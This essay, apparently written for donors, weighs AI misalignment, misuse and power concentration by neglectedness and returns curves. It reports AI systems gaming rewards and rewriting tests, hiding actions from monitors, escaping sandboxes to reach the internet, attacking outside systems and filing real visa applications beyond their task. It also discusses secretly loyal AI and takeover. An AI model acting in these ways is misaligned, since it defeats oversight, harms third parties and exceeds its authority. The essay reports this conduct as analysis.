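Developers have a commercial reason to fix misalignment that their customers can see. A coding agent that cheats, for instance by rewriting the tests its code is supposed to pass, is a bad product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company, which makes Claude, tries to prevent such cheating. In February 2026 it threw away three days of training after a model started gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards, for about a month. It found problems in over 10% of the environments in use and removed those until it had fixed them.

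Such repairs may also prevent more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other computers, and it was willing to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in the simulated cyberattack scenarios. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic was testing its own products, but it suggests that developers would do some useful safety work just to make their products better.

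AI developers have less reason to prevent misuse because the victims are seldom their customers. A developer whose system helps with a serious attack can still expect lawsuits, bad publicity and stricter regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls liability a vital tool but argues that it isn't enough alone because the incentives do not align. One problem is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Once the damages would bankrupt it, an attack ten times worse costs it nothing extra. Developers are therefore likely to do more about common abuses, which embarrass them regularly, than about rare catastrophes.

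Developers have the weakest commercial reason to act on power concentration, because the safeguards would restrict the developers themselves. In one scenario in 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, people at an AI company sell systems that are secretly loyal to them, and the economy, the army and the government come to depend on those systems. The suggested safeguards include monitoring how the company's own staff use AI and restricting access to versions that follow any instruction. Customers can't punish a company for a loyalty they don't know about, and a bigger lead over competitors usually means bigger profits.

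Shareholders would not want one employee to take over the company's systems, and no army would knowingly buy weapons that obey the manufacturer. AI developers therefore have good commercial reasons to guard against thieves and rogue insiders. They have much less reason to guard against their own chief executives, so a donor who pays for independent checks on those executives is unlikely to duplicate what the developers would do anyway.

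Critics argue that developers will fix only visible misalignment. Customers won't complain about a system that behaves well whenever people are watching, even if it would seize power given the chance. Careless fixes could also hide the problem. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning its models write out before answering, because this could teach them to conceal what they are really doing. But it discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

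Events in 2026 partly support the critics. Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed genuine warnings as false alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

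But developers also look for problems that no customer has reported. Anthropic's cheating experiment was one such search, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The criticism is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that developers will look for hidden misalignment less than the public would want, because they pay for the whole search but would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. A donor should expect companies to deal with most failures that annoy customers, but should be slower to assume they will deal with failures that might stay hidden until it is too late.

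Competition can also stop a developer from fixing a problem it knows about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warns that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In its share prospectus, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

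Amodei thinks competition can help too. In a second essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says these companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some recruits may praise a practice just to fit in. He also thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. If so, other companies could copy them all and most of the risk would remain.

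### Which risks the public would act on

William MacAskill argued in March 2025 that society will eventually spend heavily on some risks and hardly anything on others. He was answering a question in an online discussion about whether to prevent human extinction or to improve the future if humanity survives (Tremlett, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, 2025). The questioner had suggested that preventing extinction is easier to work on because more people want to do it, but also less neglected for the same reason.

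MacAskill agreed, and tried to show how much people would be willing to pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million when it assesses policies. There are about 340 million Americans, so lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 340,000 lives. At $10 million each, that is worth about $3.4 trillion (MacAskill says only that it is over $1 trillion). He doesn't expect anyone to spend this much, but he does expect this willingness to pay to turn into real effort as evidence grows that a danger such as engineered pandemics is real.

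He sees almost no such demand for some other work, like ensuring that people make the best use of resources outside the solar system. He doesn't expect society to mobilise for it even if there were signs it was urgent. He concludes that the neglect of this work outweighs any disadvantage in tractability, partly because work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked intractable a decade earlier.

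Two other participants doubted the $10 million figure. One pointed out that governments spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, so the figure may not reflect what the public wants. Tremlett said officials designed it for much smaller trade-offs. These objections weaken the estimate of trillions more than they weaken the contrast, since people care more about staying alive than about distant galaxies.

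Misuse fits MacAskill's argument well. A cyberattack on hospitals or an engineered outbreak would have visible victims, and governments already have agencies for both. Misalignment fits if early failures are frightening but survivable, but not if the first unmistakable sign is a successful takeover, because nobody will be able to respond afterwards.

It is harder to say how much attention power concentration would get without extra effort. MacAskill's comment doesn't mention it among the neglected areas, and Tyler John, a grantmaker who took part in the discussion, argued that fighting powerful people for resources is a kind of crowding, because they are all trying to gain power. Hadshar argues that almost everyone has a reason to oppose extreme concentration. But the steps towards it may be legal, gradual and popular, such as a large government contract or a useful AI adviser in every ministry,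 and the officials who would have to respond may also benefit. The public would therefore probably respond strongly to an attempted coup with robot soldiers, but weakly to the conditions that make such a coup possible.

The response also has to come in time. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined the last hundred years of technological change happening in ten, while people still thought and made decisions at their normal speed. Three months would have passed between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted a little over a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei similarly compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

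A donor who expects the public to act eventually can still fund useful work beforehand. If a government will spend billions after a scare, someone who has already drafted a good law or tested a good safeguard might affect how it spends the money. The donor should then count only the improvement in the government's response, not the whole fall in risk that follows.

### How developers and governments responded in 2026

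In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents. The following months give some evidence of what developers and governments do without donor funding.

| When (2026) | What they did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Its own forecast that its exposure was growing faster than its defences |
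| July and August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and early signs that its Astra model had dangerous hacking abilities |
| August | Anthropic paused outside hacking tests, and some riskier training for several weeks | The July disclosures |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days | A research model that gained limited internet access |
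| October | The White House told developers to disclose incidents immediately | Anthropic's report of further unintended actions |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | A decision to require higher standards |

Companies can act quickly even when doing so sets back their own work. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the September incident, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A donor who had planned in June to pay for stronger isolation of test environments at OpenAI would have brought the work forward by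 a few months at most.

Anthropic's move of 150 engineers began in early April, before the three July incidents (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic says most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. This suggests that a company may act on a forecast without waiting for public embarrassment. Such a forecast can still miss something, because Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside companies, where the three incidents happened.

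Anthropic has gone further since October. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and is moving over 100 more. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new leading model for research on making the next one more capable. In his second essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says that no incident caused the November delay and calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

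Others are less impressed. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products throughout the autumn. The blog accepts that the delay probably happened, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If he is right, delays of a few weeks remove only a small part of the risk that companies leave for others to deal with.

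Governments have moved more slowly and relied mostly on requests. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had been unable to load a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete US visa applications. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House's AI task force then demanded immediate disclosure of such incidents and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, and that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. But at the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios report.

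That could change. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, describe new lawsuits against AI companies and a public statement with more than 1,000 signatories about the risks Anthropic is taking. They also report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the day after the statement appeared, in the largest share offering ever, so the criticism had not deterred investors.

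All this depended partly on people who had made a special effort to reduce the risk. METR and Redwood Research helped to investigate OpenAI's systems, and many of Anthropic's employees signed a letter asking for a more careful pace. OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety researchers who knew what to look for. People worried about AI takeover had spent years building these organisations and persuading developers to take the danger seriously. If they had all worked on something else, the response in 2026 might have been much weaker. The next donor can take their work as given, but a large foundation considering leaving the field can't, because some of that work may depend on its funding.

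The incidents were also unusually convenient warnings, because they were noticeable and did little damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet. A donor who relies on companies to learn from accidents assumes that the accidents will stay small long enough for the companies to learn.

Finally, the companies mainly improved security, monitoring and the training of their models. These measures directly address misalignment, and tighter control over the models also makes theft and misuse harder. They do less about power concentration. Restricting which employees can use a model helps against a rogue insider, and Amodei has promised outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, which might let them notice a plot. But none of the steps in the table prevents a company's leaders from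 using its systems to gain power, so the events of 2026 give a donor little reason to expect developers to deal with that danger on their own.

### Marginal risk when a developer releases a model

Developers make a similar comparison when they decide whether to release a model. The *marginal risk* of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing technology or available models. (This differs from marginal risk reduction, which is how much extra effort reduces a risk.) If a model gives instructions for making a poison that are already widely available in libraries, releasing it adds little risk, even if the poison is very dangerous.

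*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) applies this idea to models that anyone can download. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of the method. An analyst describes the threat, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that releasing the model adds risk, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain.

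With this method, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk when people used them to search for flaws in software, partly because defenders could use them too. But they found considerable added risk from fake intimate images of real people, which seemed hard to defend against. The software finding predates the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and an analyst who repeated the exercise today might reach a different conclusion.

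Comparing each new model only with those already released can understate their combined risk, because the baseline changes with every release. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses AI in a mass attack. One developer releases a model that raises the chance to 1.2%. The next developer compares its model with a world that already has the first one, and adds another 0.2 percentage points. After ten such releases the chance is 3%, although each developer can correctly say that it added only 0.2 points.

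Suppose five companies release interchangeable, equally capable models at about the same time, and together they raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 3%. If any one company had held back, attackers would have used another company's model. Each company can therefore say that its own marginal risk is zero, even though the five together added two percentage points.

One remedy is to use a fixed baseline. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the test is whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools available in 2021. Other companies' later releases therefore can't make the model's added help look smaller. But the policy allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing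 them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic has also always warned that it might revise its key safety commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

The reason for such exceptions is sensible, since restricting access to a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally good one. But if every developer relaxes its safeguards because another has, the least careful developer influences the standard for all of them. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework, so this part of its policy may change.

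Donors have the same problem in reverse. In the example with five interchangeable models, persuading four or fewer companies to hold back achieves nothing, while persuading all five removes the full two points of risk. A donor who considered only the effect of persuading the next company would never start, so donors have to estimate the chance of persuading all five. A campaign with a 5% chance of winning a law that binds all five is worth an expected 0.1 points, even if separate campaigns at each company are worth nothing.

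In his second essay, Amodei similarly argues that only a law can make every company comply. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of the rules, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. As Ya Libnan notes, safety advocates have long replied that smaller models are dangerous too, especially if people can download and alter them. The two points can be gained only if the law covers every model that an attacker could use instead. A campaigner who exempts small developers to win votes therefore needs to know what their models can do.

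## How crowded each area is and how fast returns fall

Far fewer people work on power concentration than on misalignment, which is the main reason to think that the next person would do more good there. But nobody has counted the people and money for misalignment, misuse and power concentration using the same definitions. People also disagree about how much less an additional person achieves in a crowded field. A very small field may also have too few people to get anything done.

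### How many people work on each risk

In September 2025, organisations focused on AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The total of about 1,100 was nearly three times the 2022 figure of about 400.

This is the best available figure for misalignment, but it also includes work on other risks. Some of the technical staff study how to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help, which is work on misuse. Many of the governance staff work on several AI risks at once.

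The total also has errors in both directions. It leaves out university researchers and company engineers who do safety work without calling it that. It also includes institutes with broader interests, such as a Cambridge centre listed at 25 people, where perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the most powerful AI systems. The total is already out of date, since it lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and the company is now moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work. In March, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. This is a rough estimate based on how AI companies are staffed.

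In December 2025, Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations working on extreme power concentration through AI, and even fewer working on it full time.

Dividing 1,100 by three dozen gives a ratio of about 30 to 1. The true ratio of people working on misalignment to people working on power concentration is probably lower, because many of the 1,100 work on something other than misalignment. Those people probably include some of Hadshar's few dozen.

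Misuse has no comparable figure. Biosecurity and computer security are established professions, and most people in them never work on AI. Counting all of them would make misuse look by far the most crowded of the three risks, while counting only specialists in AI-assisted attacks might make it look fairly empty. A donor comparing misuse with misalignment should therefore compare narrower areas whose teams can be listed, such as safeguards against biological misuse and tests for hidden goals.

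### How much money each risk gets

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the fullest account of spending. It covers 13 funders, including Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
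| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, but spending on AI safety may not have tripled. Coefficient's figure for 2025 comes from the published grants of two of its funds, while the $1 billion in the second column is what it plans to spend on all catastrophic risks. Some money is counted twice because funders also give to one another, and some is missing because Coefficient's public list omits some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution.

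Much of this money depends on a few people. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the two main donors behind Coefficient, and he provides nearly half the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and some of Lightcone's funding. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) says that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation have long been in the field. If two or three of these funders changed their minds about power concentration, it could stop being neglected within a year or so.

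None of these totals is broken down by risk. Macroscopic's aims include preventing misuse. The OpenAI Foundation's programme covers defences against biological and computer attacks, model safety, and AI's effects on young people, but by November it had not published a list of grants. Only one of the 13 funders, the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin, names power concentration in its profile. It has €50 million to spend over three to seven years and lists six areas, so an equal split would give power concentration roughly €1 million to €3 million a year.

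The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to a breakdown. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each recipient to one or two areas and estimates that 86% of the fund's $34 million for 2025 went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) sorts the same money by applicants' aims. Projects aimed only at freedom, probably the closest label to power concentration, got $1.11 million. Projects aimed at both freedom and fairness got $10.71 million, those aimed only at fairness got $3.6 million, and those aimed at neither got $18.91 million. The last group got 17 times as much as the projects aimed only at freedom, but only 1.6 times as much as all the projects that had freedom among their aims.

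In 2026 the fund's Freedom Track recommended $31.22 million in grants, after the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million. According to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, all three tracks evaluate every eligible application. Some of the Freedom Track's money may therefore have gone to ordinary alignment research, and the total may not reflect a huge increase in money for preventing power concentration.

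Lack of money probably isn't limiting work on power concentration. If the field's three dozen people each cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), the whole field costs $9 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026. A large funder could easily pay to double the field if it could find people and organisations to fund.

### Whether effort should move to power concentration

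In October 2025 MacAskill argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the EA movement should spread its people and money more widely. His list of neglected areas includes power concentration, the character and welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion and the governance of space. He thinks the AI-related areas outside technical alignment and biological risk are together at least as important as those two. He also thinks an additional person would generally do more good in the neglected areas than in technical safety or safety policy. He suggests that about 15% of the movement should work mainly outside its traditional areas for now, rising to 30% or more.

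MacAskill's claim about importance groups many areas together, and power concentration alone could be much less important than alignment. His argument about crowding is stronger. AI safety has fellowships that train newcomers, and some employers offer technical researchers a starting package worth around $1 million a year. Public campaigners earn far less and attract more hatred. So people will keep joining AI safety without any encouragement, and the gap in numbers between it and the other areas is unlikely to close by itself.

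MacAskill's biggest reservation is that the neglected areas can absorb few people now, because they lack the organisations and fellowships that make it easy to start. He expects that for a while a few people will build those organisations or work out what is worth doing, while most pursue other careers and prepare to switch later. He compares this to work on AI takeover around 2014. His advice to newcomers therefore applies for now mainly to people who can start something or work well without an organisation around them.

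In May, Hutchinson (2026) asked why people who care about the very long-term future had turned towards power concentration, in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* MacAskill replied that the shift was partly a correction. He estimated that people in effective altruism and AI safety put perhaps 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour into AI safety as into extreme concentration of human power through AI. The headcount ratio of 30 to 1 falls within his range. He doesn't explain how he reached the estimate, and adjusting for quality requires judgement.

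He also reported a survey he had run in February 2026 at the Existential Security Summit. He asked people to rank nine areas as if they were placing a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, and misaligned, power-seeking AI came second. AI's effect on reasoning and decision-making tied for third with the governance of a world with advanced AI, and biological risk came fifth.

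Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warns that those who chose to fill in the form were probably not typical. The question was also about someone who could be productive anywhere, which leaves out the main obstacle he had pointed out four months earlier. The ranking shows at most where these 16 people would send someone exceptionally adaptable, and it is little guide for an ordinary newcomer who needs a job, a manager and some training.

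Hutchinson accepts that some of the shift is justified. Alignment looks more promising than it did ten years ago, because AI systems now understand human requests fairly well. AI is also advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but may be advancing too fast for governments to adapt. She adds that the US government respects the separation of powers less than people might have expected.

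Her main doubt is whether the effects would last. Preventing human extinction clearly changes the far future, but the effects of most other actions fade, often within years and nearly always over centuries. AI might make a dictatorship permanent, for instance by letting a dictator live forever. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and AI would bring a lot of it.

Hutchinson also suspects that the shift has social causes. The turmoil on OpenAI's board made people vividly aware that some leaders in AI want power. American politics has become more divided, which makes protecting democracy feel urgent. Many of the new allies of AI safety find a dictatorship more plausible than extinction, so people have an incentive, perhaps an unconscious one, to talk more about dictatorship. All of these could have changed people's priorities even if the risks had stayed the same. She now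 gives somewhat more weight to risks other than extinction than she used to, but worries that she is partly following the fashion.

Ben Millwood replies in a comment that preventing extinction has lasting effects only if the danger later falls to almost nothing, because otherwise it only delays extinction. People who expect the danger to fall usually think that humans will spread so far through space that no single disaster could kill everyone. But if distance protects people, he argues, it might also protect their ideas and institutions, including bad ones.

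MacAskill also denies that work on AI takeover is mainly about extinction. He thinks humans would have a better than 50% chance, perhaps 80%, of surviving past 2100 after losing control to AI, since keeping some of them alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, finds the arguments for extinction quite compelling. If MacAskill is right, the harm from takeover lasts because AI systems stay in charge. That makes it harder to argue that a takeover would be permanent but that a dictator with the same systems would soon lose power.

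A simple calculation shows how strong Hutchinson's doubt would have to be to justify working on takeover instead. Suppose AI takeover and extreme power concentration are equally likely, equally tractable and equally bad if permanent. Suppose too that a takeover would certainly be permanent, and that a dictatorship matters only if it is permanent. If returns are logarithmic and 30 times as many people work on takeover, the next person should choose power concentration if a dictatorship has more than about a 3% chance of being permanent. The threshold is 10% if 10 times as many people work on takeover, and 1% if 100 times as many do.

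Many people who share Hutchinson's doubt would still put the chance of a permanent dictatorship above 3%. For them, the argument from crowding holds if returns fall as fast as the calculation assumes.

### Whether crowding lowers returns

*Against neglectedness*, an essay criticising how 80,000 Hours compares problems, disputes that assumption. It objects that the ITN formula builds diminishing returns into its definitions, when how fast returns fall is an empirical matter that varies by field.

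The essay proposes estimating the rate from a field's own history, by comparing how much progress each unit of effort brought at different times. If R is the effort so far, the next unit achieves an amount proportional to

(R + 1)^D − R^D

where D describes how fast returns fall. When D is 1 they don't fall at all, and when D is 0.5 total progress grows with the square root of effort.

The comparison between misalignment and power concentration depends heavily on D. Suppose the two fields were alike except that 30 times as many people had worked on misalignment. Under logarithmic returns, the next person would achieve 30 times as much on power concentration as on misalignment. Under square-root returns they would achieve about 5.5 times as much, and with D at 0.8 about twice as much. In that last case, a modest difference in size or tractability could make misalignment the better choice.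 Nobody can yet estimate D for either field, because nobody has measured how much risk the work so far has removed.

Returns might fall slowly in a large field for several reasons. A bigger problem usually contains more easy tasks, so people take longer to use them up. For example, creating a robust system of global governance involves far more work than wiping out a single tropical disease. Early work can also reveal good projects that nobody knew about, or develop the tools such projects need. And people don't always do the best things first, so a crowded field can still neglect something important. When the essay was written, only 4 of the 76 British animal charities listed on Wikipedia seemed to focus on factory farming, which its author considers by far the most important animal welfare problem.

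The essay argues that crowding hardly matters for problems that bring almost no benefit until they are completely solved. This is true if everyone knows how much work the solution takes and enough people will stay to finish it, since the last person-year is then worth no more than the first. But when nobody knows how much work is needed, Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of unknown difficulty still applies. The essay's objection is therefore strongest for well-understood engineering projects and weaker for research into how to align superintelligence.

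The essay is most convincing about personal fit. A few unusually well-suited people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so the difference between two people in one field may be larger than the difference between two fields for an average person. 80,000 Hours pointed out in a reply that its framework already allows personal fit to make up to a hundredfold difference. That would more than offset a thirtyfold difference in crowding. An excellent alignment researcher who would be a mediocre campaigner should probably stay in alignment.

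80,000 Hours also says it considered many of these complications. It expects them to narrow the gap between AI safety and crowded problems such as climate change, but not to reverse their order.

Recent evidence suggests that AI safety is crowded in some areas but not in others. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish one in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in 2025. One more junior researcher probably adds much less now than in 2022. But good small projects still go unfunded. In a $1 million funding round described by Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and only 33 received grants. Coefficient has invited people to found new safety organisations and offers some of them more than $200 million, which suggests that it is short of capable founders.

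A donor and a jobseeker need different measures of crowding. One reply to *Against neglectedness* proposes measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of its funding multiplied by the square root of its talent. More money then makes each person more productive, but if returns to effective resources are logarithmic, diminishing returns exactly offset that gain. The value of the next person therefore depends only on how many people there are, and the value of the next dollar only on how much money there is. Under this model, tripling a field's funding would cut the value of a further donation by two-thirds but leave the value of a new researcher unchanged.

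### Increasing returns in a half-built field

When a field is very small, each new person can be worth more than the one before. Suppose a group wants to prevent coups by requiring tests for secret loyalties in military AI systems. It needs engineers to design the tests, lawyers to draft the requirement and people who know the legislators. The first lawyer achieves little, because there is no test yet to write into the law. Once the engineers have designed one, another lawyer might be exactly what the group needs. But when a dozen lawyers are already working on the bill, a thirteenth would mostly repeat their work.

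An S-shaped curve describes this pattern. In the invented example below, N people remove a share N² / (N² + 100²) of a risk, so 100 people remove half of it.

| People working on the risk | Share of the risk removed | Further share the next person removes | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| 25 | 6% | 0.45% | 1.1 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.64% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.16% | 0.4 |
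| 400 | 94% | 0.03% | 0.07 |

The next person to join a field achieves the most when it has about 58 people, and over three times as much when it has 50 people as when it has 10. A newcomer would therefore do less good by choosing a field of 10 people because it is less crowded than by joining an equally important field of 50.

The last column uses a measure from MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. They split the progress from an extra unit of work into two factors, neither of which is neglectedness:

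progress per extra unit of work = (full solution / total work it requires) × leverage

The first factor measures how easy the problem is overall, and doesn't depend on how much work people have already done. Leverage is how much an extra unit of work achieves now, divided by the average over the whole job. The whole job can be less than a full solution. In the table, it is removing 80% of the risk, which takes 200 people, so each removes 0.4% on average. When 50 people are at work, the next one removes 0.64%, so leverage is 0.64 / 0.4, or 1.6.

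Neglectedness is always highest in the emptiest field, whereas leverage can rise as a field grows before it falls. But measuring neglectedness requires only a count of people or dollars. To estimate leverage, a donor needs to know how much work the whole problem will take, which nobody knows for any of the main AI risks. Leverage is therefore more useful for thinking clearly about a field than for scoring it.

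If power concentration has a curve like this one, Hadshar's few dozen people could be close to its steepest part, or far below it if the work needs several hundred people before it starts to produce results. At least one grantmaker expects the first 50 people who enter to have a hard time, because so much of the early work is finding out what needs doing.

The number of people a field will have also matters more than the number it has today. Suppose someone is considering joining the field of 10. If it would otherwise stay at 10, they remove 0.2% of the risk. If it is about to grow to 50 anyway, they bring it to 51 and remove 0.64%. If new funding is about to bring in 400 people, they remove only 0.03%. These figures assume that the later arrivals come in time to help and would come whether or not this person joined.

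A founder can have a much larger effect by bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed away. In the example, a founder who joins the field of 10 and creates useful jobs for 40 others raises the field's total risk reduction from 1% to about 21%. The true gain is smaller, because those 40 people would have done some good elsewhere. A foundation can get a similar benefit by paying for many people at once. Adding 90 people to the first 10 removes another 49% of the risk, or 0.54% per person, more than twice what a single newcomer would remove.

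Supporters of any struggling cause can claim that it just needs a few more people, so a funder should ask exactly what is missing. An unfilled role that is holding up several other people's work is a good sign of increasing returns. If nobody can say what the next ten people would enable the existing staff to do, adding people to the field would probably achieve little, either at its current size or at any size.

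### How the assumed curve changes an estimate

In some simple models from 2023, the estimated value of a career in AI safety depends heavily on the choice of returns curve. The models measure this value in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. They assume that about 350 people worked in the field at the time.

Under the first model's assumptions, the ideal number of people is 100,000, and they would lower the risk by 20 percentage points in total. With logarithmic returns, the next person would prevent 49 microdooms. Under a second model's assumptions, growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by 10 points, and every newcomer would contribute equally, preventing about 10 microdooms each.

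A third model assumes that the 350 people had lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them were responsible for 90% of the reduction. On average, each person then prevented 286 microdooms, but the median person prevented only 31. The model divides up what the field has already achieved, so it doesn't estimate what one more person would add.

These headcounts are now out of date, and the reductions of 10 and 20 points were guesses. It is still useful to keep the first model's total, a fall of about 20 points with 100,000 people, and change only the curve. The S-shaped curve in this table is steepest at about 1,700 people.

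| Assumed curve | Microdooms the next person prevents, with 350 people | With 1,100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 49 | 16 |
| Square-root | 17 | 9.5 |
| Straight line | 2 | 2 |
| S-shaped | 15 | 38 |

With 350 people, the logarithmic estimate of the next person's value is about 25 times as high as the straight-line one, although both assume that 100,000 people would achieve the same total. Growth from 350 people to 1,100, the number in 2025, cuts the next person's value by two-thirds under logarithmic returns but more than doubles it on the S-shaped curve.

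Someone who leaves alignment because the field has tripled since 2022 is relying on an assumption about how fast returns fall, as well as on a headcount. Logarithmic returns are a less safe assumption for a young field, so a newcomer comparing misalignment with power concentration should try at least one other returns curve for power concentration before trusting a thirtyfold advantage.

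## When a smaller risk should come first

Suppose misalignment poses a 20% risk and power concentration a 5% risk, and the two outcomes would be equally bad. Someone with a million dollars to spend should put power concentration first if the money would remove more than four times as large a share of that risk as of the misalignment risk. For example, if a million dollars would remove 0.1% of the misalignment risk, that risk would fall by 0.02 percentage points. The same million would have to remove more than 0.4% of the power concentration risk to do better.

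In general, a smaller risk comes first if

(share of the smaller risk removed) / (share of the larger risk removed) > (size of the larger risk) / (size of the smaller risk)

Both shares count only the reduction caused by the same extra unit of effort, not any that would have happened anyway. They therefore depend on how many people already work on each risk, as well as on how tractable it is. If returns are logarithmic, the smaller risk could have a fourfold advantage because a quarter as many people work on it, or because half as many people work on it and it is twice as tractable.

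If AI takeover were ten times worse than a dictatorship, the smaller risk would need a fortyfold advantage to come first, instead of a fourfold one. By rough headcounts, about 30 times as many people work on misalignment as on power concentration. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, this gives work on power concentration about a 30-fold advantage, which is well above four but short of forty.

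### A cheap fix that already exists

Some developers run filters that check a model's answers for weapons instructions before users see them. Suppose a smaller company offers a capable model without a filter, because adapting an existing one would cost $300,000 and attract no customers. If misuse is a 5% risk and the filter would remove half a percent of it, the filter would lower the risk by 0.025 percentage points. At the rate above, spending the same $300,000 on alignment research would remove 0.006 points. The filter would therefore remove about four times as much risk, even though misuse is the smaller risk.

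A donor can buy the filter only once, though, so someone with a million dollars should pay for it and give the remaining $700,000 to alignment research. Together these remove 0.039 points, almost twice as much as giving the whole million to alignment.

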